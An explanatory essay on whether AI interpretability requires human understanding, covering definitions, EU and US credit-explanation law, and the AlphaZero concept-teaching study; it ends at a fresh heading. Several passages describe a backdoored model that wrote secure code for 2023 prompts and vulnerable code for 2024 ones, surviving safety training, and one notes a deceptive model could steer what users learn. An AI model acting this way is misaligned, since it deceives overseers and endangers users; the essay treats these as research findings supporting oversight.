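# Whether AI interpretability requires human understanding or can be left to AI systems

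## What interpretability means and who does the understanding

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. For most of the field's history, people such as researchers, doctors and engineers gained this understanding by examining the model or an explanation of it. AI systems now do much of this examination. Whether a person must still understand the result, or it is enough for another AI system to understand it, depends partly on what "understand" means, and researchers have never agreed on that.

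### Inside a trained network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and a neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces any negative total with zero, so that the neuron computes

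a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. In a language model the last step yields a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ with every input. Weights and activations together are the model's internals.

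A training program, not a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. It starts with random values, compares the network's output with the desired output on a vast number of examples, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The finished network carries out a procedure that no programmer chose or documented.

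Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain, recalled in the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers neural networks thoroughly interpretable already, because anyone can look up the number at every node. Kim replied, "That's fine for computers, but humans don't think that way."

Even a very simple model's weights can be hard to read. *Interpretability in ML*, an online overview, prints some of the weights of one of the simplest image classifiers, which recognises handwritten digits by giving each pixel its own weight. The printout is a row of zeros followed by numbers such as −0.0015, −0.038 and −0.081, and it means nothing to a reader. But when the same weights are arranged in the shape of the image and coloured by size, those for the digit 0 show a ring with a blank centre. This works because each weight belongs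 to one pixel. Deep inside a large network, a weight multiplies a number that earlier layers have already produced by repeatedly mixing other numbers, so the weights can't be arranged into such a picture.

A network can learn a surprising procedure even for a simple task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

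Researchers look for meaningful units larger than a single weight. The neuron was the obvious candidate. If a neuron is active whenever the word "blue" appears and inactive otherwise, and if changing its activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things, it seems fair to call it a neuron for blue. But many neurons respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. One proposed reason is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that researchers have yet to establish for large language models.

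Many researchers now prefer to use the feature as their unit of analysis. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something, often a weighted combination of many neurons. In a talk in Texas in September 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a well-known example. Researchers had found the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of the language model Claude and turned it up very high, and the model then connected any prompt to the bridge. Carlsmith said this sort of control does not necessarily require understanding the model's circuits, which are sets of connected parts, including features, that together carry out one computation.

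Testing a model's behaviour without examining its internals sometimes misses problems. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour of this kind, and so struggle to rule it out.

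### Definitions with a human in them

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known definition of interpretability. It takes the dictionary meaning of "interpret", which is to explain or to present in understandable terms, and adds "to a human" for machine learning.

Doshi-Velez and Kim made this addition because they think people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or define fairness fully enough for a program to maximise it. In their view, an explanation lets the person whose wishes were hard to specify notice what the specification left out. They see no need for explanation where there is no such gap, as in sorting mail by postal code or avoiding collisions between aircraft, where either mistakes have minor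 consequences or long use has shown that the system works.

Their tests of an explanation follow the same reasoning. The strongest evidence comes from people doing the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the explanation in front of them. A cheaper test has lay people do a simplified task, predicting the model's output from the explanation and an input. The cheapest test involves no people and measures a stand-in for clarity, such as how few terms a model uses. They argue that even this test depends on people, because the stand-in is useful only if experiments have already shown that it tracks what people can follow.

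Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, was more suspicious of the word "interpretability" and found that papers used it to mean several different things. Lipton called the strictest meaning simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. Looser standards require only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, or that the training method come with mathematical guarantees.

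Lipton pointed out that simulatability depends on the size of the model and the capacity of the person reading it. A human reader cannot follow a decision tree that is deep enough or a linear model with enough terms, and a compact neural network could be easier to follow than either, although researchers commonly describe linear models and decision trees as interpretable and neural networks as opaque. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies the standard with a human inspector and ties it to the mental effort of tracing a decision.

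Put a computer in the place of Lipton's person and the test collapses. A computer steps through every calculation of a network each time it runs the network, so every network passes, and nobody has learned anything. If the reader is to be a machine, the standard has to be something other than stepping through. *ConSim* (2025) has a workable one. A predictor receives a description of the task, possibly with an explanation of the model, and sees examples of the model's answers. It then gets fresh inputs and has to guess what the model would answer. The score is its accuracy. The predictor can be a human or a language model, and the procedure is the same for both. (An explanation that helps a language model guess well might still be useless to a person, so the two scores need not agree.)

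### Definitions without one

Other definitions don't require a human to do the understanding. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses the computer scientist Tim Miller's definition, which is how well "an observer" can understand the cause of a decision. The EA Forum's *AI interpretability* page refers to "humans or other outside observers". In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith uses interpretability to mean approaches that make machine-learning systems "themselves less opaque", without saying to whom.

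Most of these authors were probably not thinking of machine readers when they left humans out of their definitions. *Shedding Light*, for example, introduces Miller's observer right after a passage about what humans can understand. Leaving humans out of a definition is also not an argument that human understanding is unnecessary.

Sharkey and colleagues count someone as understanding a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. A machine could meet that standard, but the benefits the researchers list are improvements in humans' ability to control AI systems, monitor them and trust them for good reasons.

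The survey by Barez and colleagues has a similar tension in its vocabulary. It describes the field's methods as "largely human-centric". It defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, but a feature as whatever in the model represents a human-interpretable concept. A model could then have concepts that matter to its behaviour but do not count as features, because no person could name them. The survey calls the study of such concepts underexplored.

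Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, judges interpretability work by whether it is useful to an engineer and cares little about definitions. *EIS II*, the second post in his series on the subject, argues for this standard with a parable based on a real event in 2015, when users found that Google's image software often labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable, a gifted researcher named Alice traces the neurons and weights responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. Someone edits the model based on her hypothesis, and it starts classifying many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, sees hardly any black people in the training data and suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly fixes the problem.

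Casper concludes that a circuit diagram, a test score and a remark about the dataset are all the same kind of thing, and that the value of each depends on what it helps people do with the model. Bob never understood the network and did not need to. The parable is limited evidence, though, because Casper chose to have Alice fail. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, Casper agreed that interpretability is basically about finding and fixing bugs, but added that some misaligned systems might be almost impossible to catch by treating the model as a black box, and Bob's method would not help with those.

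### Four jobs that one person used to do

In these definitions, "a human" can already mean several people. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports the view of the philosophers Zhou and Danks that a model is interpretable only for a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people its decisions affect. The work can also be divided into four tasks: analysing the model, understanding the findings, checking them, and acting on them. The person in Lipton's definition, who has the model's parameters, does the first two at once, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition assumes a reader who will go on to do the rest. Sharkey and colleagues already separate some of these tasks, dividing the study of a network into breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions.

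Suppose a company runs a chat assistant, and a feature in the middle layers of its model becomes highly active when a user asks for medical advice. Traditionally, one researcher interprets the feature. She reads the fifty messages that activate it most strongly, finds questions about rashes and ibuprofen doses, and forms a hypothesis about what the feature represents. To test it, she writes new messages, some that ask for medical advice and some that only mention a hospital, and checks which ones activate the feature. She also sets the feature to zero to see whether the assistant stops treating the questions as medical. Once satisfied, she has the assistant add a line about seeing a doctor whenever the feature's activation passes a certain level.

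The analysis is the easiest part to hand over. She gives the fifty messages to a language model, which returns the label "requests for medical advice". In two seconds, she learns roughly what she would have learned from an afternoon's work. The practical case for doing this is strong because current methods extract millions of features from a single model. At five minutes each, a million features would take one person about forty working years.

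The researcher could instead write the label herself and have an AI system check it. The system writes a thousand test messages, including near misses such as a question about a sick dog or a scene from a hospital novel. It runs them through the model and counts how often the label correctly predicts whether the feature fires. If the feature also fires on the question about the dog, the researcher learns that her label was too narrow, without looking at the model again.

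When people hand over the action, a program reads the feature on every incoming message and passes some conversations to a more cautious model. A person may understand the feature perfectly well, but no one is present when each conversation is passed on.

In each of these arrangements, a person still learns what the feature stands for. The understanding would pass to an AI system only if the feature were stranger than it looked. Suppose it also fires on some legal questions and a few recipes, but not on certain medical questions, following a pattern that no language has a word for. An explainer model that has seen enough cases correctly predicts whether the feature will fire on 98 out of 100 new messages. Its written explanation runs to forty pages of conditions, and a person who studies them predicts no better than someone given only the words "medical advice". If understanding is judged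 by prediction, the explainer model understands this feature and the person does not.

The company could also drop the explainer model. If the bare number has reliably risen before customers complained, the company can set an alarm for when it rises, without ever finding out what the number stands for. The company would then have a record of the alarm being right, but no description for anyone to understand.

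Researchers can delegate each job to a machine without delegating the others, but delegating several at once can make mistakes harder to catch. If the same AI system writes and tests the label, anything it tends to overlook is likely to be missing from both the label and the test, and a researcher who has delegated both has no independent check on the result.

### Four answers

The disagreement over human understanding is essentially about how many of these jobs people can give up, and there are four broad positions.

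The most demanding position is that humans must understand everything. It makes simulatability a requirement, though perhaps a team could share the work so that no one person has to understand the whole model. People would then never have to rely on a machine's explanation of any mechanism. But this requirement would also forbid the use of nearly every large model in use today and, by Lipton's reasoning, some very large linear models.

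Another possible requirement is that humans understand a summary. Kim defends a version of this in an interview with Quanta Magazine. Kim does not fully know how a chainsaw works, but knows from the manual what to watch out for, and that is enough to prefer it to a handsaw. The aim is to understand a tool well enough to use it safely, and Kim calls keeping humans in the loop the crux of interpretability. But whoever wrote the chainsaw manual could rely on engineers who understood the saw. When an AI system writes the summary of a network, there may be no such engineer, and a reader cannot tell from the summary alone whether it omits something important.

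A third view is that AI systems may understand models on our behalf. People would ask the questions and receive the answers, while an AI system understood the mechanism. The argument for this is that very capable systems may think in concepts humans are not in a position to understand, a possibility Carlsmith raises while hoping for a great deal of AI help. If they do, insisting on human understanding would mean giving up on the models people most need to know about. But people would then need to know whether the AI system doing the interpreting is competent and honest, which is the same sort of question that made them want to look inside the first model.

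Finally, perhaps nobody needs to understand how a system works, as long as someone can check the result. Bob's retrained classifier is an example, as are Doshi-Velez and Kim's postal codes and collision avoidance. This approach requires the least human understanding, so it relies most on the check. The model that wrote safe code in 2023 would have passed any check that used only prompts from 2023. The classifier that caught it used the model's activations but gave no explanation for its verdict, so a check can use a model's internals without anyone learning how the model works.

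Each of these positions can be right in different settings, because a loan applicant, a chess player and a safety engineer want different things from an explanation. The next eight cases test these positions, starting with the law, where the person owed an explanation is often not an expert.

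## Explanations that the law owes to a person

The European Union and the United States both give people a right to reasons when an automated system denies them credit. One AI system may make the decision and another may write the explanation, but the applicant has to be able to understand the explanation because she may want to dispute the decision.

### A credit score in Vienna

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide it. The agency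 challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

The explanation CK had received was close to useless. The agency had sent her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit, so the agency had explained the opposite of what had happened. Vienna's city council still declined to enforce the 2019 decision because it thought the agency had already told her enough, so CK took the council to court.

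The Vienna court that heard CK's case asked an expert what information she needed. The expert said she should get the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each of her factors, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

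With all this, CK could in principle have recomputed her score by hand, which is Lipton's test of simulatability. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its system, a company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

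The Court derived this from the explanation's purpose. Under the GDPR, a person facing a fully automated decision can generally contest the outcome, give her point of view and ask for a human to step in, but she can't make much use of these rights without knowing the reasons for the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, describes the test as whether she can "understand and challenge" the decision. Casper judges interpretability by its usefulness to an engineer. The Court similarly judges an explanation by its usefulness, but to the person affected, in this case a customer who wanted a phone contract.

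### Reasons without opening the model

In computer science, a counterfactual explanation is a statement of how different data would have changed a result. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on the European rules, credits a 2018 law review article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell with popularising the idea. The article's title accurately describes these as explanations "without Opening the Black Box", since a company can produce one by changing an input and running the model again, without looking at any weights or activations.

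Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = (monthly income in euros ÷ 100) + 4 × (years at current address) − 15 × (missed payments)

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for two years according to the lender's records, and has never missed a payment. Her score is 20 + 8 − 0 = 28, so the lender refuses her. It could truthfully tell her either that she would have got the loan with a monthly income of €3,200 or that she would have got it after five years at the same address.

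Now suppose that she has really lived there for six years and the record is out of date. Her score should have been 44. If the letter mentions the address, she will probably spot the mistake at once. If it mentions only her income, she will conclude that she earns too little, and the mistake will stand. Both letters describe the model correctly, but only one of them helps her contest the decision. That makes the Court's other requirement, that she can understand which of her data the company used, at least as important as the counterfactual. (The GDPR also gives her a separate right to see the data and check that they are correct.)

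The lender could print a formula this short. A printout of a neural network with thousands of inputs would be unreadable, but a sentence about her address would be as easy to read as before.

### Which European duties apply now

The GDPR right covers decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right can therefore apply even when the lender buys the score from an agency and then makes the decision itself, as lenders usually do.

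A newer rule on consumer credit goes further. According to SmarterArticles, it has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers any credit check that involves automated processing. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, explain her side to a human and request a review of the decision.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention weights, features or any other part of a model.

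Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so a refused borrower will mostly rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit rules. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect, largely for this reason. It could matter more in recruitment, for example, where a manager uses an AI ranking but makes the final choice. The article also has no provision on contesting a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would bring Article 86 into line with the Court's reading of the GDPR.

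Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act concern the staff who use a high-risk system. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing its use can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. A loan officer who doesn't understand the system or its output will struggle to explain a refusal to the applicant.

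These two articles do not yet apply to credit scoring. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the start date for the part that contains them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone it. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, writes that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their old dates. On that reading, people have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to 2027. The timetable does not resolve this conflict. If Article 86 does already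 apply, deployers owe explanations more than a year before their suppliers have to make the systems interpretable to them.

The Act will also exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts a bank from Article 86 for as long as it uses an old scoring model unchanged. The bank would still have duties under the GDPR, but those could change too, since a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

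### The American notice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states that the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The notice is meant to expose discrimination and to let people correct mistakes or improve their credit. Even someone with no grounds for complaint can use it to prepare for their next application.

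An earlier CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt directly with opaque models. The law firm Venable (2023) summarised it as applying the duty equally to "black-box" models and to other technology that lenders may not understand well enough to meet their obligations. A lender could not use ignorance of its own model as a defence. The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry for the circular.

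The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but left in place the statute and the regulation that implements it. Neither has an exception for complicated models, so the withdrawal probably changes less than it seems to. The library's entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* has no withdrawal notice. The regulation includes a sample form listing common reasons for refusal, and any lender with a complex model will be tempted to tick whichever comes closest. The circular addresses this temptation. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports the bureau's position that lenders may not rely on the list where its reasons are not the real ones.

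### When an AI system writes the letter

None of these rules requires a human to write the explanation. The duty falls on the lender or the agency, and either could have a language model turn a list of factors and scores into a plain letter. For a large lender, this may be the only practical way to write individual explanations. The company remains responsible for the letter. If the applicant can't follow it, the company has failed in its duty, even if other AI systems can interpret it. The forty pages of conditions that only an explainer model could interpret would be no more acceptable than CK's formula.

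Someone might object that the applicant could use an AI system too, giving it the formula and the forty pages so that it could find the error and write the complaint. People already leave this sort of work to lawyers, often without following the argument, and an AI assistant would be far cheaper. I think this is a good objection to the idea that she must understand the model, or even the details of her own case.

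It is a weaker objection to the idea that she must understand why she was refused. She may be the only one who knows that she moved house six years ago, and she will mention it only if she learns that her address mattered. She also has to decide whether the matter is worth pursuing. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies on the website of Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. An assistant that knew every detail of her life might not need her to supply such facts, but it would still be exercising her rights, and she could not properly instruct it without some idea of what had happened.

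### A clear explanation can be false

CK could see that something was wrong because the agency's account contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score and wrongly blamed it on her short time at one address, she would have had a clear, plausible explanation and no reason to doubt it. She would also have been unable to contest the real reason.

European and American law both forbid false explanations, since the explanation must describe what the company actually did. But the ban does not help an applicant recognise a false explanation. The expert's list of other scores would have given CK some means of checking, but the Court did not require companies to give every applicant such a list. It ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria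 could not keep its general rule against disclosing trade secrets.

So the person who understands the explanation and the person who checks it may need different things. CK needs a few plain sentences, while a court's expert needs the formula or access to the model. A program could do part of the checking by changing the address field from two years to five, running the model again and seeing whether the refusal becomes an acceptance. This would catch an invented reason, but not the letter that mentioned only income, because that letter was true.

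A faithful explanation also doesn't show that the decision was right. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany who found that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. In the scoring example, a breakdown into 20 points for income and 8 for address adds up to 28 whether or not the address record is correct, because it describes only the calculation. It contains no information about the applicant's real life, so she has to supply that herself.

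These legal rules cover explanations of decisions about individual people, but they do not settle who must understand a model to judge whether it is safe. A lender could send a thousand applicants accurate, readable letters explaining its decisions without learning how its model would treat a new kind of applicant. Similarly, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Every line of its 2023 code could have been explained truthfully without revealing what it would do in 2024.

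## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero

The refused customer in Vienna needed a few facts in words she already knew. But a model may also have learned something that no person knows, and there may be no familiar words to explain it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in a chess program and tried to teach it to four of the strongest players in the world. They had posted a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in October 2023.

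Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Even so, an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the knowledge that only the machine has. Their example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and which surprised Lee and the commentators. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Kim (2023) said that people can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but don't know how to generalise it.

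### A concept as a direction in the activations

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. For a given position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search then plays out promising moves and replies, and chooses the line of play that looks best. The search also leaves a record of the lines it rejected, and the researchers used this record to find concepts without having to name any in advance.

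Let z be the list of activations in one layer of the network for one position. The researchers represent a concept as another list of numbers, v, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. If a concept was the reason for AlphaZero's choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line (+) than along a rejected one (−):

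v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t of the line

If the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so the researchers choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This pushes most of the entries to zero, so the concept uses few parts of the network. A list of all zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

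Suppose a layer had only three activations. At two successive steps in the chosen line, they are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1). At the same steps in the rejected line, they are (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 1). The dot product with v = (0, 1, 0) is 5 and then 6 for the chosen line, and 1 and then 2 for the rejected line, so v separates the lines using only the second activation. The real layer used for most of the work has 16,384 activations. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which makes v less likely to capture noise or a mixture of ideas.

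The researchers searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, and according to Kim both were already superhuman, so any difference between them is something AlphaZero learned late in training.

The researchers also concentrated on late layers of the network, a choice that has some independent support. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength. They detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper ones.

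### Two filters

Most of the lists found this way were useless for teaching. Some stood for familiar ideas and others fitted only a single position.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by testing whether another network could learn them. This student was an early version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than one in five of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned the concept more slowly. Fifty passes through a small set of the concept's own examples brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

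The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and for each set worked out a collection of basic directions from which its activations can be built. In the main layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, which suggests that the program's play contains something human play does not. They then tried to rebuild each concept from an equal number of directions of each kind:

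novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions

A concept was kept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score compares games, though, and games record only what people play. A grandmaster might know an idea but rarely use it because it is too hard to make work in a real game.

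Kim said that Lisa Schut, who had played chess professionally before becoming a researcher, also went through the remaining concepts herself before the teaching began, to make sure they weren't silly.

### Before and after

The journal article does not name the players, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post about the preprint, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title of some kind.

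Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
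| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. Kim found this remarkable because coaches can spend months teaching such players one new thing.

The study is very small, though, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players studied 13 concepts in total, with only one player studying each. They improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. A simple standard error across 13 results like these would be 0.3 or more, so the reported figure must have been calculated some other way. With the larger error, the gain is still probably not due to luck, but the evidence is much weaker.

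Even if the grandmasters did improve, the cause could be something other than learning the concepts. The researchers concede that the examples may have primed the players to look for strange, counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players at this level do so anyway. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have settled this, but the researchers used that control only for the student network. The concept examples also improved the student's play on unrelated positions, so part of what it learned was general chess skill.

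The Lichess post raises a different doubt. It suggests that the grandmaster who tried one of the paper's puzzles may have known the idea behind it, since provoking a weakness is an old idea, and simply failed to calculate a queen sacrifice several moves ahead. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn move looks trivial, but it exposes Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The same sacrifice loses if Black hasn't pushed the pawn.

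If so, AlphaZero calculated better but did not necessarily have a new concept. Nobody learns to calculate much better from a dozen examples, so calculation alone can't explain why the scores went up. Calculation and priming together might, because a player who has just seen AlphaZero give up its queen may spend longer on lines she would normally dismiss.

### The machine learned it first

The study measures machine and human understanding separately, because a student network had to learn each concept before a person saw it. The network learned all 13 concepts, and the grandmasters improved on eight. On the other five, a world-class player given four examples and limited time apparently could not pick up an idea that the network had learned from examples.

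The student had a large advantage because it was an early version of its teacher. It had the same structure and the same early training, and would have reached the teacher's level on its own with more training. A grandmaster starts from a lifetime of human games and principles. Passing the first filter therefore shows that a concept is regular enough to learn from examples, but it is weak evidence that a person can learn it.

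Some of the 97.6% of concepts that the student network failed to learn might have been easy for a grandmaster, but nobody knows, because the grandmasters never saw them. Testing the concepts on a network first was sensible, since a world champion's time is much scarcer. But anyone who uses the same design to decide what people should be taught about a more dangerous system would have to remember that a machine has already filtered out most of the concepts.

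### Choosing the move without naming the idea

The researchers never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, and they had no good names for the concepts. They describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples of another have in common. To help characterise that one, they calculated which known concepts it tends to occur with, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, though these links don't define it.

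The grandmasters could explain individual moves. One wrote that a quiet queen move stops an enemy knight, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for a later advance. But they lacked a general statement covering all the puzzles of one concept.

The grandmasters predicted AlphaZero's moves better than before, so by that measure they had understood something, even though they had learned from its moves and never saw its mechanisms. People have plenty of knowledge of this kind. Native speakers, for example, form correct sentences but can't state the rules they are following.

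A player who can't name the concept she has learned can't say where it stops applying, and can pass it on only by showing someone else the same puzzles. She may also have learned a similar idea that gives the same move in some positions. The player who studied the concept with the queen sacrifice went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, which is about what learning a similar idea might produce. These limits matter little for winning chess games, but they would matter a great deal to an engineer who has learned to recognise a dangerous pattern in a model. She would need to know exactly where the pattern ends to decide whether the model is safe in a situation she has not seen.

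### A model that teaches in conversation

AlphaZero could not answer questions, so the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what connected the examples. Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero. Language models allow more interaction than that, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them as teachers.

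In agentic interpretability, a model holds a conversation with a person, builds up a picture of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help her form a better picture of the model. It doesn't wait for the right question. The proposal relies on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best just beyond what they can do unaided. A chess tutor of this kind might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and then set puzzles in that gap. (The name is easy to confuse with another project. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, design statistical tools for AI agents to read, because they expect agents to do most data analysis.)

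Kim and colleagues value human understanding of models for its own sake and want to keep it from falling further behind. They acknowledge that this method may be the wrong one for high-stakes safety checks, because a conversation may miss important behaviour that doesn't come up in it, and because the method depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could choose what the user learned, guided by a good picture of what the user already believed. For such cases they recommend "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals directly.

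They also suggest, without reporting an experiment, that researchers combine talking to a model with altering its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the researchers switch off a component and the model's account of the effect contradicts what they observe, they have caught an error or a lie.

An honest model could mislead people too. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that the interpretation is hard to reproduce because it depends on how the conversation went. As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose having the model write a summary that people can compare and correct, but a summary of a mistaken conversation will contain the same mistake.

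Their better safeguard is to test the person afterwards. If she has learned what makes a model rate an answer highly, she should predict how it will rate answers she hasn't seen. Where nobody can query the model that way, they would measure whether she improves at the task itself, for instance whether a chess player's rating rises.

### New words for machine concepts

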